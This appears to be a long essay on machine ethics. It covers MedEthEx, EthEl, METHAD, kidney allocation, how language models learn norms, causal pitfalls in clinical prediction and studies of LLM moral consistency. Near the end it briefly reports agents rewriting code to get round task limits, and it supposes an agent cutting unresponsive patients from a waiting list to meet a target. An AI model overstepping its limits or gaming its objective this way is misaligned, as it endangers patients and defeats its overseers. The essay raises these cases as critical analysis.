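Formosa and Ryan argue that a machine could do better than a person in a particular case even if no one has settled the nature of moral truth. A driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, while a machine might have time to weigh moral considerations. But the engineers who write the car's rules seem a better comparison than the driver, because they can spend months on the same choice and discuss it with other people.

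Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry about moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. Formosa and Ryan take the worry seriously but think it would be perverse to reject better decisions so that people can go on making worse ones. They suggest that people could keep their skills through relationships, literature and video games. That may be true of moral skill in general, but a loan officer who no longer decides hard cases will probably get worse at deciding them.

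The remaining reason for building moral machines is that we learn about morality by trying. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because human moral behaviour depends on emotion, circumstance and evolutionary history as well as on ethical theory. Formosa and Ryan cite Anderson and Anderson, who claim to have used machine learning to extract a new principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. If the claim is right, it justifies research, but it doesn't give a bank or hospital a reason to use the resulting machine.

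### The risks of letting a machine do the weighing

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave et al., 2019) lists failure, manipulation and the loss of human responsibility among the risks of building ethical machines. These risks are greater for a machine that weighs considerations itself than for one that applies a fixed limit. If a bank lets a program weigh each applicant's hardship against the risk of default, the program may make a different mistake in each case, and an auditor can't find the mistake by checking a cutoff. An applicant who learns that the program favours people with sick children can falsely claim to have one. She could also lie about her income to meet a fixed cutoff, but the bank can check that against her tax return.

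A loan officer who believes the program has already considered fairness has less reason to consider it herself, so responsibility may weaken. Anderson and Anderson want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it. Formosa and Ryan think regulation can fill a responsibility gap by making owners or manufacturers legally responsible. They compare this to a dog owner's responsibility for an animal she doesn't fully control. Such regulation would help an injured person get compensation, but it wouldn't by itself make the loan officer examine the next application more carefully.

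### Agents built on language models

The premise about unforeseen situations is harder to resist now than it was in 2019. Rosas thought the robots of the time needed only built-in ethics, because each dealt with a limited range of facts. He expected machines to need moral principles of their own once they could learn about any subject, including social life, and move freely in the world. Language models don't fully meet that description, but a single model can deal with medication, mortgages and divorce, and an agent built on it can act as well as write.

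Suppose the bank gives such an agent five tools, and it processes a loan application in ten steps, using one tool at each. There are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences of tools, not counting anything the agent writes. Most of those sequences are pointless or harmless, so the agent's ability to read documents and send letters matters more than the number of sequences. The shopkeeper's bank statements might show payments to a divorce lawyer. If the agent mentions them in a refusal letter and posts it to the home she shares with her husband, he may learn that she plans to leave him. A program that only turns a dozen facts into a score can't do that kind of harm.

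Agents of this kind do strengthen the premise, but partly because of choices the bank makes. The bank can withhold the tool that sends letters, or have an employee read each letter first, and a loan application can usually wait a day. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend restrictions of this sort. They take up staff time, which the bank often hoped to save. The strong conclusion is more plausible for agents that work quickly across many tasks with nobody available to answer their questions.

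Language models also make the two conclusions harder to separate. A program with a 20% cutoff has nothing to interpret. If the bank instead instructs an agent to "treat vulnerable customers with care", it may intend only to impose a constraint, but the result depends on how the model applies the words "vulnerable" and "care" to a customer nobody at the bank had in mind. The bank has left some of the moral weighing to the model, whether or not anyone there decided to.

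## How ethical principles are built into a machine

Engineers have three main ways of giving a machine ethical principles. In a top-down design, people state the rules or duties and the program applies them to each case. In a bottom-up design, people supply examples or feedback, and a training procedure finds a pattern that fits them. A hybrid design combines the two, and often people choose which considerations count while a program learns how to balance them.

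### Programs that apply stated principles

Utilitarianism is probably the easiest moral theory to program, because it reduces ethics to arithmetic. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a utilitarian program called JEREMY. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would give each person affected, on a scale from −2 to +2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two figures for each person, adds up the results, and recommends the action with the highest total.

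In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues retell a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that poses a problem for such a program. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. He is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and freeing him would take the match off the air for fifteen minutes. Suppose a user of JEREMY rates his pain at −2 and each viewer's enjoyment at +1, calls both very likely, and enters 0 for everyone if the rescue starts now. Leaving Jones there scores −1.6 for him and +0.8 for each viewer, so three viewers are enough to outweigh him. A wider scale would raise the number of viewers needed, but enough viewers would always outweigh him. Anderson and her co-authors moved on to a different theory for a similar reason, since utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five.

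A program that follows rules can check whether an action breaks a promise without adding up all the action's consequences. If engineers write the rules in a formal logic, they may also be able to prove that the program obeys them, which Fisher and colleagues consider a clear advantage of the top-down approach. But rules conflict, and a rule against lying that allows no exceptions forbids a lie that would save a friend from a murderer. The philosopher W. D. Ross therefore listed seven "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and not causing harm. A stronger duty can override any of them, but Ross offered no method except intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, and a program has no intuition.

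Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, add that concepts such as justice and autonomy are too vague to program. They think the biggest problem is choosing the principles, because moral theorists disagree about them.

### MedEthEx and the refused treatment

Ross gave no method for deciding between conflicting duties, so Anderson and colleagues tried to have a program learn one from cases. The program, MedEthEx, advises on a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a doctor recommended. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

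The program uses three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. Nonmaleficence means not harming the patient and, in this program, also preventing harm. Beneficence means promoting the patient's welfare. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Accepting a patient's refusal of treatment scores −2 for nonmaleficence if it will probably lead to severe harm that the treatment would have prevented, −1 for some harm and 0 for none. Beneficence is scored in the same way, according to how much improvement in quality of life the patient would lose.

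For autonomy, accepting the patient's refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, while trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the illness and what will probably happen without treatment, no outside pressure such as a lack of money forces the decision, and no influence such as pain, medication or an irrational fear distorts it.

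The researchers trained the program on four refusals. Each cell of the table gives the score for accepting, then the score for trying again.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −2 / +2 | −2 / +2 | +2 / −1 | Accept |
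| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, probably because he is depressed | 0 / 0 | −2 / +2 | +1 / −1 | Try again |

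The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical conditions that are true of all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It uses the differences between the two actions' scores. For the religious patient, the scores for accepting minus those for trying again are −4 for nonmaleficence, −4 for beneficence and +3 for autonomy. The program treats these three numbers as an example of a preferable action, and the same numbers with their signs reversed as an example of an inferior one. It starts from the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, which covers all the right answers and all the wrong ones. It then adds and tightens conditions until it has excluded the wrong ones.

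Let N, B and A stand for an action's advantage over the alternative on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. MedEthEx learned that the action is preferable if any of these lines is true:

- A is at least 3.
- N is at least −1, B is at least −3 and A is at least −1.
- N is at least 1 and A is at least −2.
- B is at least 3 and A is at least −2.

A doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

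Suppose the man with diabetes and a weak heart refuses a new heart tablet because a neighbour has wrongly told him that it destroys the kidneys. His doctor expects some preventable harm if he goes without it, but no other change in his quality of life. Accepting his refusal then scores −1 for nonmaleficence, 0 for beneficence and +1 for autonomy, while trying again to persuade him scores +1, 0 and −1. So trying again has an advantage of 2 on nonmaleficence, 0 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy. That satisfies the line beginning "N is at least 1", and the program advises the doctor to try again. If the man had fully understood the tablet and simply wanted no more medicines, accepting would have scored +2 for autonomy. Its advantage on that duty would then be 3, and the program would advise the doctor to accept.

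Harm and lost benefit each have three levels here and autonomy has two, which makes 18 possible cases. The learned rule favours accepting in 11 and trying again in seven. Anderson and Anderson report in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that the rule gave the correct answer in all 14 cases outside the training set. They believe nobody had stated the rule explicitly before.

The 14 cases are a weaker test than they seem. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept one that will do less harm, so the religious patient's case settles eight of the 14. Similar reasoning from the other training cases settles four more. The program had to go beyond its examples in only two cases, where a refusal that wasn't fully autonomous would lead to some harm or severe harm but no loss of benefit, as with the heart tablet. Its answer to both is plausible,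 but two cases are very little evidence that the method can handle unexpected ones.

A simpler program would multiply each duty by a fixed weight and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues say that weights can't express how the duties relate to each other, and algebra on their numbers supports this. If the weights are n, b and a, the chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b > a. The religious case requires 3a > 4n + 4b. Together these require 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

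However, the conflict depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +9 instead of +2, weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 1 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The numbers on the scale are therefore moral judgements too, and they limit what a program can learn from the examples.

The doctor also has to make a difficult judgement before MedEthEx can apply the rule. The program turns her answers to questions about the case into scores, but she must decide whether a false belief about kidneys makes the refusal less than fully autonomous. After that, the remaining steps are easy enough to do without a computer.

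### A system that reminds patients to take their medicine

Anderson and Anderson used the same rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. Unlike MedEthEx, which only advises, EthEl acts on the rule's results. A doctor enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the same two facts about its benefit. As the hours pass, the system raises its scores for reminding the patient and lowers its scores for staying silent. It reminds the patient once the rule favours doing so. If the patient ignores or refuses the reminder, the system contacts an overseer once the rule favours that.

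Suppose missing a heart tablet could cause severe harm, worth 2 points, after ten hours. Suppose also that the scores change at a constant rate and the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous. After two and a half hours, contacting the doctor scores +0.5 for nonmaleficence and not contacting the doctor scores −0.5. The difference is then 1, the minimum the rule requires, so EthEl contacts the doctor. If the worst outcome were only some harm, worth 1 point, EthEl would wait five hours. It would never report someone for refusing a vitamin with a modest benefit and no effect on harm, because the difference in beneficence could reach only 2 and the rule requires 3.

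The Andersons say that EthEl just meets Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, because it uses an ethical principle to calculate the best action. They also put the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that can find the patient, bring the medicine and email the overseer. But the version of the principle in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* leaves out the condition about autonomy, perhaps only for brevity. Under that version, the robot must challenge any refusal that would lead to harm or a severe loss of benefit. A robot that followed it literally would report the religious patient to his doctor, although the correct answer in the training cases was for the doctor to accept his refusal.

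The three duties also leave out privacy and the concerns of relatives, which Misselhorn includes among the values that can conflict in the care of elderly people. An email to a doctor clearly affects privacy. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) extends the general approach to a simulated robot and a real one. Slides on the website of Internet2 (2017), a research network, show a version with seven duties, which include keeping commitments, keeping the battery charged and preventing the patient from staying immobile too long, but none of the seven concerns privacy. When a reminder is due, the robot compares six actions. Notifying someone scores −2 for autonomy, a warning −1 and a reminder 0, and the robot chooses the reminder.

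Companies now sell robots that do some of this work. Berlinger (2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot that looks like a desk lamp. It can keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but it can't access financial data even if the user asks it to. The restriction on financial data is a fixed constraint, so applying it doesn't require balancing duties.

### Advice for ethics committees and transplant surgeons

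METHAD covers a wider range of medical cases than MedEthEx. It recommends for or against starting, continuing or withdrawing a treatment. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a proof of concept. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) calls it the world's first algorithm for advising on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions.

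*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists some of METHAD's inputs, including the treatment's likely benefits and harms, the patient's age, capacity to make decisions and willingness to take risks, and whether the patient would prefer a longer life to a better one. Another input is whether an advance directive (instructions the patient gave beforehand) applies.

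METHAD feeds these inputs into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted arrows. One concept might be the patient's capacity to decide and another the patient's autonomy, and the weight on the arrow between them determines how strongly the first affects the second. The network produces a number from 0 (against the treatment) to 1 (in favour). Training adjusts the weights to bring these numbers closer to the known answers in 69 difficult cases that had gone to clinical ethics committees and appeared in the medical ethics literature.

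Meier and his co-authors call the first results promising. It would be hard to claim much more from sixty-nine cases, since the system is supposed to handle many kinds of dilemma. *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, a 2025 report on a competing system, objects that METHAD misses the details of a case and the stories behind it. For example, a daughter might say that her father wrote his advance directive in despair after his wife's death and had since changed his mind. Someone at the hospital would have to turn her account into a number before the program could use it.

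There is little evidence on such tools in general. A 2023 review, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, found 44 publications on the subject, only one of which drew on empirical research.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also want to help decide which patient should receive a kidney. About 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for one when they wrote in 2021, and one surgeon told them about being woken at 3 a.m. to choose a recipient within minutes. Their team first asks people which facts about patients should and should not affect the choice. It then removes duplicates, adds facts that ethicists consider relevant and checks the revised list with new participants. Next, participants choose between pairs of imaginary patients or opt to flip a coin. For example, one patient may have waited longer, while the other may have a better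 chance of a successful transplant. A learning program then models each participant's judgements from these choices.

The number of possible conflicts rises quickly with the number of facts on the list. If every fact favours one patient or the other, three facts produce three kinds of conflict, ten produce 511 and twenty produce 524,287. No one will answer that many questions, so the team has to ask about some of the conflicts and infer the answers for the rest.

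The researchers also want to correct the models for ignorance, confusion and bias. For example, they would measure how participants' choices change when given more information, then predict what others would have chosen with the same information. The surgeon at 3 a.m. could compare her choice with a model trained on hundreds of her own earlier judgements. If the two disagreed, she would have a reason to think again. Such a model might catch a mistake she made because she was half asleep, but probably not one she makes consistently when awake.

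| | MedEthEx | METHAD | Kidney project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accept a refusal or try again | Start, continue or withdraw treatment | Which patient gets a kidney |
| Inputs | Scores for three duties | Medical facts and the patient's wishes | Facts that people consider morally relevant |
| Source of examples | Bioethicists' answers to 4 cases | 69 published ethics committee cases | Survey participants' choices |
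| Evidence | Agreed with ethicists on 14 further cases | First results that its makers call promising | Preliminary surveys of what people consider relevant |

All three are hybrids, in which people choose the duties or facts that matter and a program learns how to combine them. The program therefore needs fewer examples, and its answers are easier to explain. MedEthEx, for example, can show its rule to a doctor who asks for a reason. A purely bottom-up system would learn from descriptions in people's own words. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine 1,000 participants each describing 100 moral problems, and a neural network learning from these descriptions to predict which actions people will call wrong. The network might predict these judgments very well, but it couldn't give reasons that people would recognise as such.

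### How language models acquire norms

Language models first learn to predict human writing, which contains a great deal of moral opinion. Developers then train them towards particular norms, using people's preferences, written principles or both.

To train a model on preferences, the developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In a common version, the predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), where d is the difference between the two scores. If a refusal letter that explains the bank's reasons scores 2 points higher than a curt one, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. This method is bottom-up because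 the people comparing answers don't have to say what makes one better.

Developers can train a model on principles written in ordinary language, using a model to do much of the work of comparing drafts with those principles. The model might criticise a draft and rewrite it to fit a principle, or choose which of two drafts fits better. The developer then uses the rewritten drafts or the choices as training data. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution". Both combine firm prohibitions with broader guidance that needs interpretation.

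Training of this kind is also a hybrid, but it doesn't produce explicit rules like the four lines in MedEthEx. Training on a principle about honesty changes a vast number of the model's internal weights, and the developer can't look up a line that represents the principle. Publishing a principle therefore doesn't prove that the model follows it, so researchers have to test the model's behaviour.

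### Whether morality can be written down as rules

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons partly by claiming that morality can't be codified. On this view, no list of rules would let someone without moral judgement reach the right answer in every situation. If computers can only follow such lists, adding more rules won't enable them to do what a person with good judgement does.

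Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete formalisation of common-sense morality. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example that many people think having five or ten dependent children is a reason to give a patient a kidney, but the children may count for less, or not at all, if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A programmer could add an exception for that, but would soon need exceptions to the exception. MedEthEx couldn't represent such an exception with its present duties, because a larger advantage on any duty can only help an action.

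A machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the rules, and a large neural network can represent considerations that favour an action in one context and count against it in another. The objection is about rules that a person could state and apply, and a trained network's billions of numbers are not rules of that kind, even though the network turns inputs into scores by fixed arithmetic. If a network matched good human judgement in every case, this would show that a machine can compute the answers even if no one can write down the rules behind them, but it wouldn't settle whether the machine understood the answers.

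New cases remain a problem, however, because many different patterns fit any limited set of examples and give different answers outside it. A person with good judgement may notice that the one unusual fact in a new case is the one that matters, while a trained model applies whatever pattern it found, which may have little to do with what matters.

Anderson and Anderson have a procedure for correcting such mistakes. If ethicists give different answers to two cases with the same scores, the scores must be missing something, so the researchers add a duty or use a finer scale. If Purves and his colleagues are right, this process never ends. That may not matter much to a hospital with a narrow use for the program, since a rule about refused treatment can help without covering all of morality. It matters more for a language model, because users may ask it about anything.

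### Whose judgements the examples contain

MedEthEx's examples rely on the views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the project's own ethicist. The researchers believe these views reflect a consensus, which they also used to judge the 14 test cases. The perfect score therefore shows that the rule agrees with these ethicists, not that they are right. Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree about many cases. They would limit machines acting alone where ethicists disagree, which is sensible, but somebody still has to decide whose disagreement counts.

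Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer to start with the public, partly because it pays for public hospitals and may have valid concerns that experts overlook. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Nearly everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. Most also wanted smoking and drug or alcohol abuse to count, though hospitals mostly don't consider them. People disagreed about criminal records and dependants.

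A majority can be unfair to people who are poorly represented in it, such as patients with a history of alcohol abuse. The researchers correct for ignorance and for biases that participants recognise, but this would not remove a prejudice that nearly everyone endorses. Even removing a fact that people think shouldn't count isn't enough, because postcodes can stand in for race and wealth. The team suggests comparing the chances of Black and White patients who are otherwise similar, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the care programme.

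Larger sources of examples have biases of their own. *Robot Be Good* mentions a proposal by the computer scientists Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki to search the web for actions people have considered acceptable. Such a search would find the opinions people publish most often, which may not be the ones most people hold. The developer of a language model writes its principles and chooses the people who compare its answers. Fisher and colleagues warn that the maker of a machine may impose one culture's morality on another. A bank that buys access to a foreign company's model may do this to its customers without noticing.

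Anderson and colleagues left Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, justice, out of MedEthEx. They hoped to add it later if bioethicists turned out to agree about it, but noted that ethicists in other fields disagree about what is just. Whether to lend to the shopkeeper and whom to put on the nurse's list are largely questions of justice, so MedEthEx's success with refused treatments gives little reason to expect the same method to work for either.

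## What a machine can know about the consequences of its actions

To decide well about the man with diabetes and a weak heart, the clinic has to predict how ill he will become, predict how much a nurse's calls would change that, and understand why the change would matter to him. A program can be very good at predicting illness and still be unable to predict the effect of the calls or understand why it would matter.

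### A model that ranked asthma patients as safe

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. In a 2015 paper, Rich Caruana and colleagues recalled that one of these models had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's team trained a more readable model on the same records and found the pattern again, but this time a doctor could see and remove it.

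A hypothetical example shows how dangerous the pattern could have been. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, and in the past it gave intensive care to all those with asthma and no others.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Death rate in the hospital's records | 5% | 10% |
| Death rate without intensive care | 20% | 10% |
| Death rate with intensive care | 5% | 8% |
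| Lives saved per 100 patients given intensive care | 15 | 2 |

A model trained on a hospital's records ranks patients with asthma as the safest. If the hospital sends them home because of this ranking, 20 of them die instead of 5.

The usual notation for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has learned P(death | asthma) = 5%, the death rate among asthmatics whom doctors treated as they normally would. The hospital needs to know P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%. Here "do" marks an action the hospital takes rather than something it observes. The two numbers can differ whenever past decisions affected the outcomes in the records.

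The mistake also affects how the hospital uses its beds. If it has 100 intensive care beds and fills them with the patients at highest predicted risk, they all go to people without asthma. Then 20 asthmatics die, along with 8 of the patients in intensive care and 80 of the remaining 800, for a total of 108 deaths. If the hospital instead gives the beds to the patients who benefit most, 5 asthmatics and 90 others die, for a total of 95.

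Testing the model on more of the hospital's old records wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions about those records are correct. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because if every asthmatic went to intensive care, no record shows what happens to one who goes home. The 20% has to come from another source, such as a doctor's knowledge of what pneumonia does to lungs that are already inflamed. A randomised trial would also provide it, but no ethics committee would allow one. If some asthmatics had missed intensive care, researchers could compare them with the rest. But doctors may have kept the beds for the sickest, which would make intensive care look less effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between the two groups, but they have to assume that no other difference matters.

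Retraining could make things worse. Suppose the hospital sends its asthmatics home for a year and then retrains the model on that year's records. The new model puts their risk at 20%, so the hospital puts asthmatics back in intensive care. A year later the records show 5% again, and the hospital follows the next model and sends them home. Each model matches the previous year's records, but every second one leads the hospital to withhold intensive care from patients who die without it.

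The clinic's ranking has a similar gap, because a program that predicts cost, or even illness, doesn't estimate how much the nurse's calls would help. A patient with advanced cancer may be very ill and gain little from the calls, while a man who keeps forgetting his heart tablets may gain a lot. The shopkeeper's 15% is also a prediction about the kind of loan the bank used to make. If the bank charges her more interest to cover the risk, the larger repayments may make her more likely to default. The score also doesn't predict what a refusal would do to her shop.

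Suppose a better program correctly estimates that intensive care lowers an asthmatic's risk of death by 15 percentage points. Its data record each death as a 1 in a column. If someone relabelled the column "overdue library book", the program would do the same arithmetic and recommend the same patients. A nurse who understands why the 15 points matter can notice when they matter less, for example to a woman near the end of her life who would rather die at home than gain a few weeks in intensive care. The designers could add patients' wishes as an input, but only after someone had realised that those wishes were relevant. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of understanding requires feeling.

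### Effects that a system ignores

A program's decisions don't reflect effects that its objective gives no weight, that its data don't record, or that come after the period it predicts. If better control of the man's diabetes would save his sight ten years later, a one-year prediction like the care algorithm's leaves out that benefit, whichever outcome the designers choose to predict. A trading program may also have no measure of the damage it does to its owner or the market. This weakness became famous in 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders.

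The same problem is less obvious in lending. When the bank refuses the shopkeeper, she may borrow from a more expensive lender, fall behind and get a missed payment on her credit file. Suppose that raises her default risk from 15% to 25%. If she applies to the bank again, its model will rate her as riskier, and the earlier refusal will look wise. The refusal helped to cause the missed payment, but the model cannot connect the two because the bank's records contain only loans that it made.

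The effect of a refusal also depends on what other banks decide. Suppose five banks each refuse 40% of applicants like her. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%. If all five buy the same scoring model and use the same cutoff, the chance is 40%. Each bank's model predicts default equally well in both cases, but none measures whether a refusal sends her to a competitor or closes her shop. A regulator with data from all five banks could measure this.

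*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that today's AI systems operate within rigid objectives that people programmed in advance. That describes a lending score fairly, but it fits agents built on language models less well, because they work out their own steps towards a goal. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) mentions agents that changed their surroundings to reach a goal, for instance by rewriting code to get round the limits on a task, and warns that such shortcuts would put patients at serious risk. An agent instructed to shorten a clinic's waiting list might remove everyone who doesn't answer the phone, including patients who are too ill to answer.

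Ranisch and Salloch also describe how errors build up when several agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output. If five agents each get their step right 98% of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes, the chain is right about 90% of the time (0.98<sup>5</sup>). An agent that schedules appointments may do its own job perfectly but rely on a wrong diagnosis from an earlier agent.

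Ranisch and Salloch are most interested in slower effects. Some systems under discussion would ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent to treatment, and over time this could change what patients and doctors think consent is. Mechanical ventilation changed ideas about death in a similar way. Nobody could include such an effect in a system's objective, because nobody knows yet what it will be. Ranisch and Salloch are clear that they are anticipating these changes, since hospitals have tested few of these systems.

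### Whether language models weigh one wrong against another

Language models learn about consequences from a much wider source than a table of past loans. People have written about what pneumonia does to asthmatics, and about husbands who find out that their wives plan to leave. A model trained on that writing can often predict what would happen if a hospital sent asthmatics with pneumonia home, even though the hospital's records can't show it. It is harder to establish whether such knowledge guides the model's judgement when considerations conflict.

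If a model weighs moral considerations against each other, its choices should at least fit some ranking of them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. Each question described two wrongs in one sentence each, and the model had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity (respect for religious and cultural purity).

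The researchers compared seven principles in all 21 possible pairs. They wrote out each pair at six levels of severity and showed it in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could measure with a single question how strongly a model favoured "1" over "2".

The easiest test was whether the answers a model favoured, even slightly, fitted a single ranking. A model fails if, for example, it rates injury worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than injury. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. A stricter test required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

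Another test allowed a model to switch between several rankings, as a person might who sees some merit in each. A model would fail if it always judged injury worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty, but judged injury worse than disloyalty only half the time. No mixture of rankings can produce that pattern, because any ranking that puts injury above unfairness and unfairness above disloyalty also puts injury above disloyalty. Thirteen sets passed.

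The 36 passes are more impressive than they look. Of the 2<sup>21</sup> ways to answer 21 questions, only 5,040 (the number of ways to order seven things) fit a ranking, so a model that guessed would pass about once in 416 sets. These models' choices therefore had a good deal of order, but it often depended on an irrelevant detail, the position of the two situations in each pair. Swapping them changed the ranking, or changed how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second mildest.

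A model that always answers "1" could even get a perfect score. If the researchers always list the seven wrongs in the same order, the model will rank them in that order, and in the reverse order after the swap. Wasson and colleagues accept that passing their tests doesn't prove that a model weighs anything, since a process with no moral content could also produce a ranking. Failing is more informative, because it shows that no ranking of the wrongs could have produced the model's choices.

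They also found that averaging hides the disorder. When they averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models produced a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest, much as most people had in an earlier study. But these rankings matched none of the individual sets.

| How strongly the model favours each judgement | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Average |
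|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury is worse than unfairness | 90% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Unfairness is worse than disloyalty | 90% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Injury is worse than disloyalty | 30% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Ranking, worst first | None | Injury, disloyalty, unfairness | Unfairness, injury, disloyalty | Injury, unfairness, disloyalty |

When a bank reads that a model "puts fairness above loyalty," the claim may describe an average like this, but each of the bank's customers gets a single answer.

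The study has limits. The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, and a model that reasons first may choose differently. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide the probabilities. They also relied on people's ratings of which principle each wrong violated and how severe it was. People rated physical harm as more severe than disloyalty at every level, which may explain part of the averaged ranking. Human moral judgements shift with the order of presentation too, and nobody has settled whether the models' judgements shift more.

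### Answers that change when they shouldn't, and answers that don't change when they should

A clinic might ask the simpler question of whether a model gives the same advice twice. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas in medical ethics and put each one three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B. The models had to answer yes or no to a proposed action. Claude and Llama gave the same answer all three times in every case that they answered. DeepSeek did so in 85% of cases, and GPT-5 and Gemini fell in between.

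Two models chosen at random agreed on 79% of the cases, compared with about 53% if they had answered at random with the same overall shares of yes and no. Llama, the smallest and oldest of the five, answered yes 17% of the time, while the others did so between 39% and 44% of the time. This difference did not show in Llama's ratings of its own certainty, which averaged 0.83, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.

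Mitsuyama and colleagues chose not to set correct answers, so their figures measure consistency, not quality. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of quality, because developers train them on much of the same text. In an earlier comparison, *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, three models agreed with each other on 76.8% of answers, compared with 55.9% for doctors. The models may have been better at finding the right answer, or they may have learned the same conventional one. Repeating a question word for word also can't show whether the answers would change if someone rephrased it.

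Several studies have tested how language models' moral judgements respond to changes in a question's wording or context. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that models preferred doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very small changes to the labels in a prompt could alter the values that a model appeared to prefer. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites research on morally irrelevant distractors, which found that incidental emotional context could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A loan decision shouldn't change because the applicant mentions that it has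 been raining all week.

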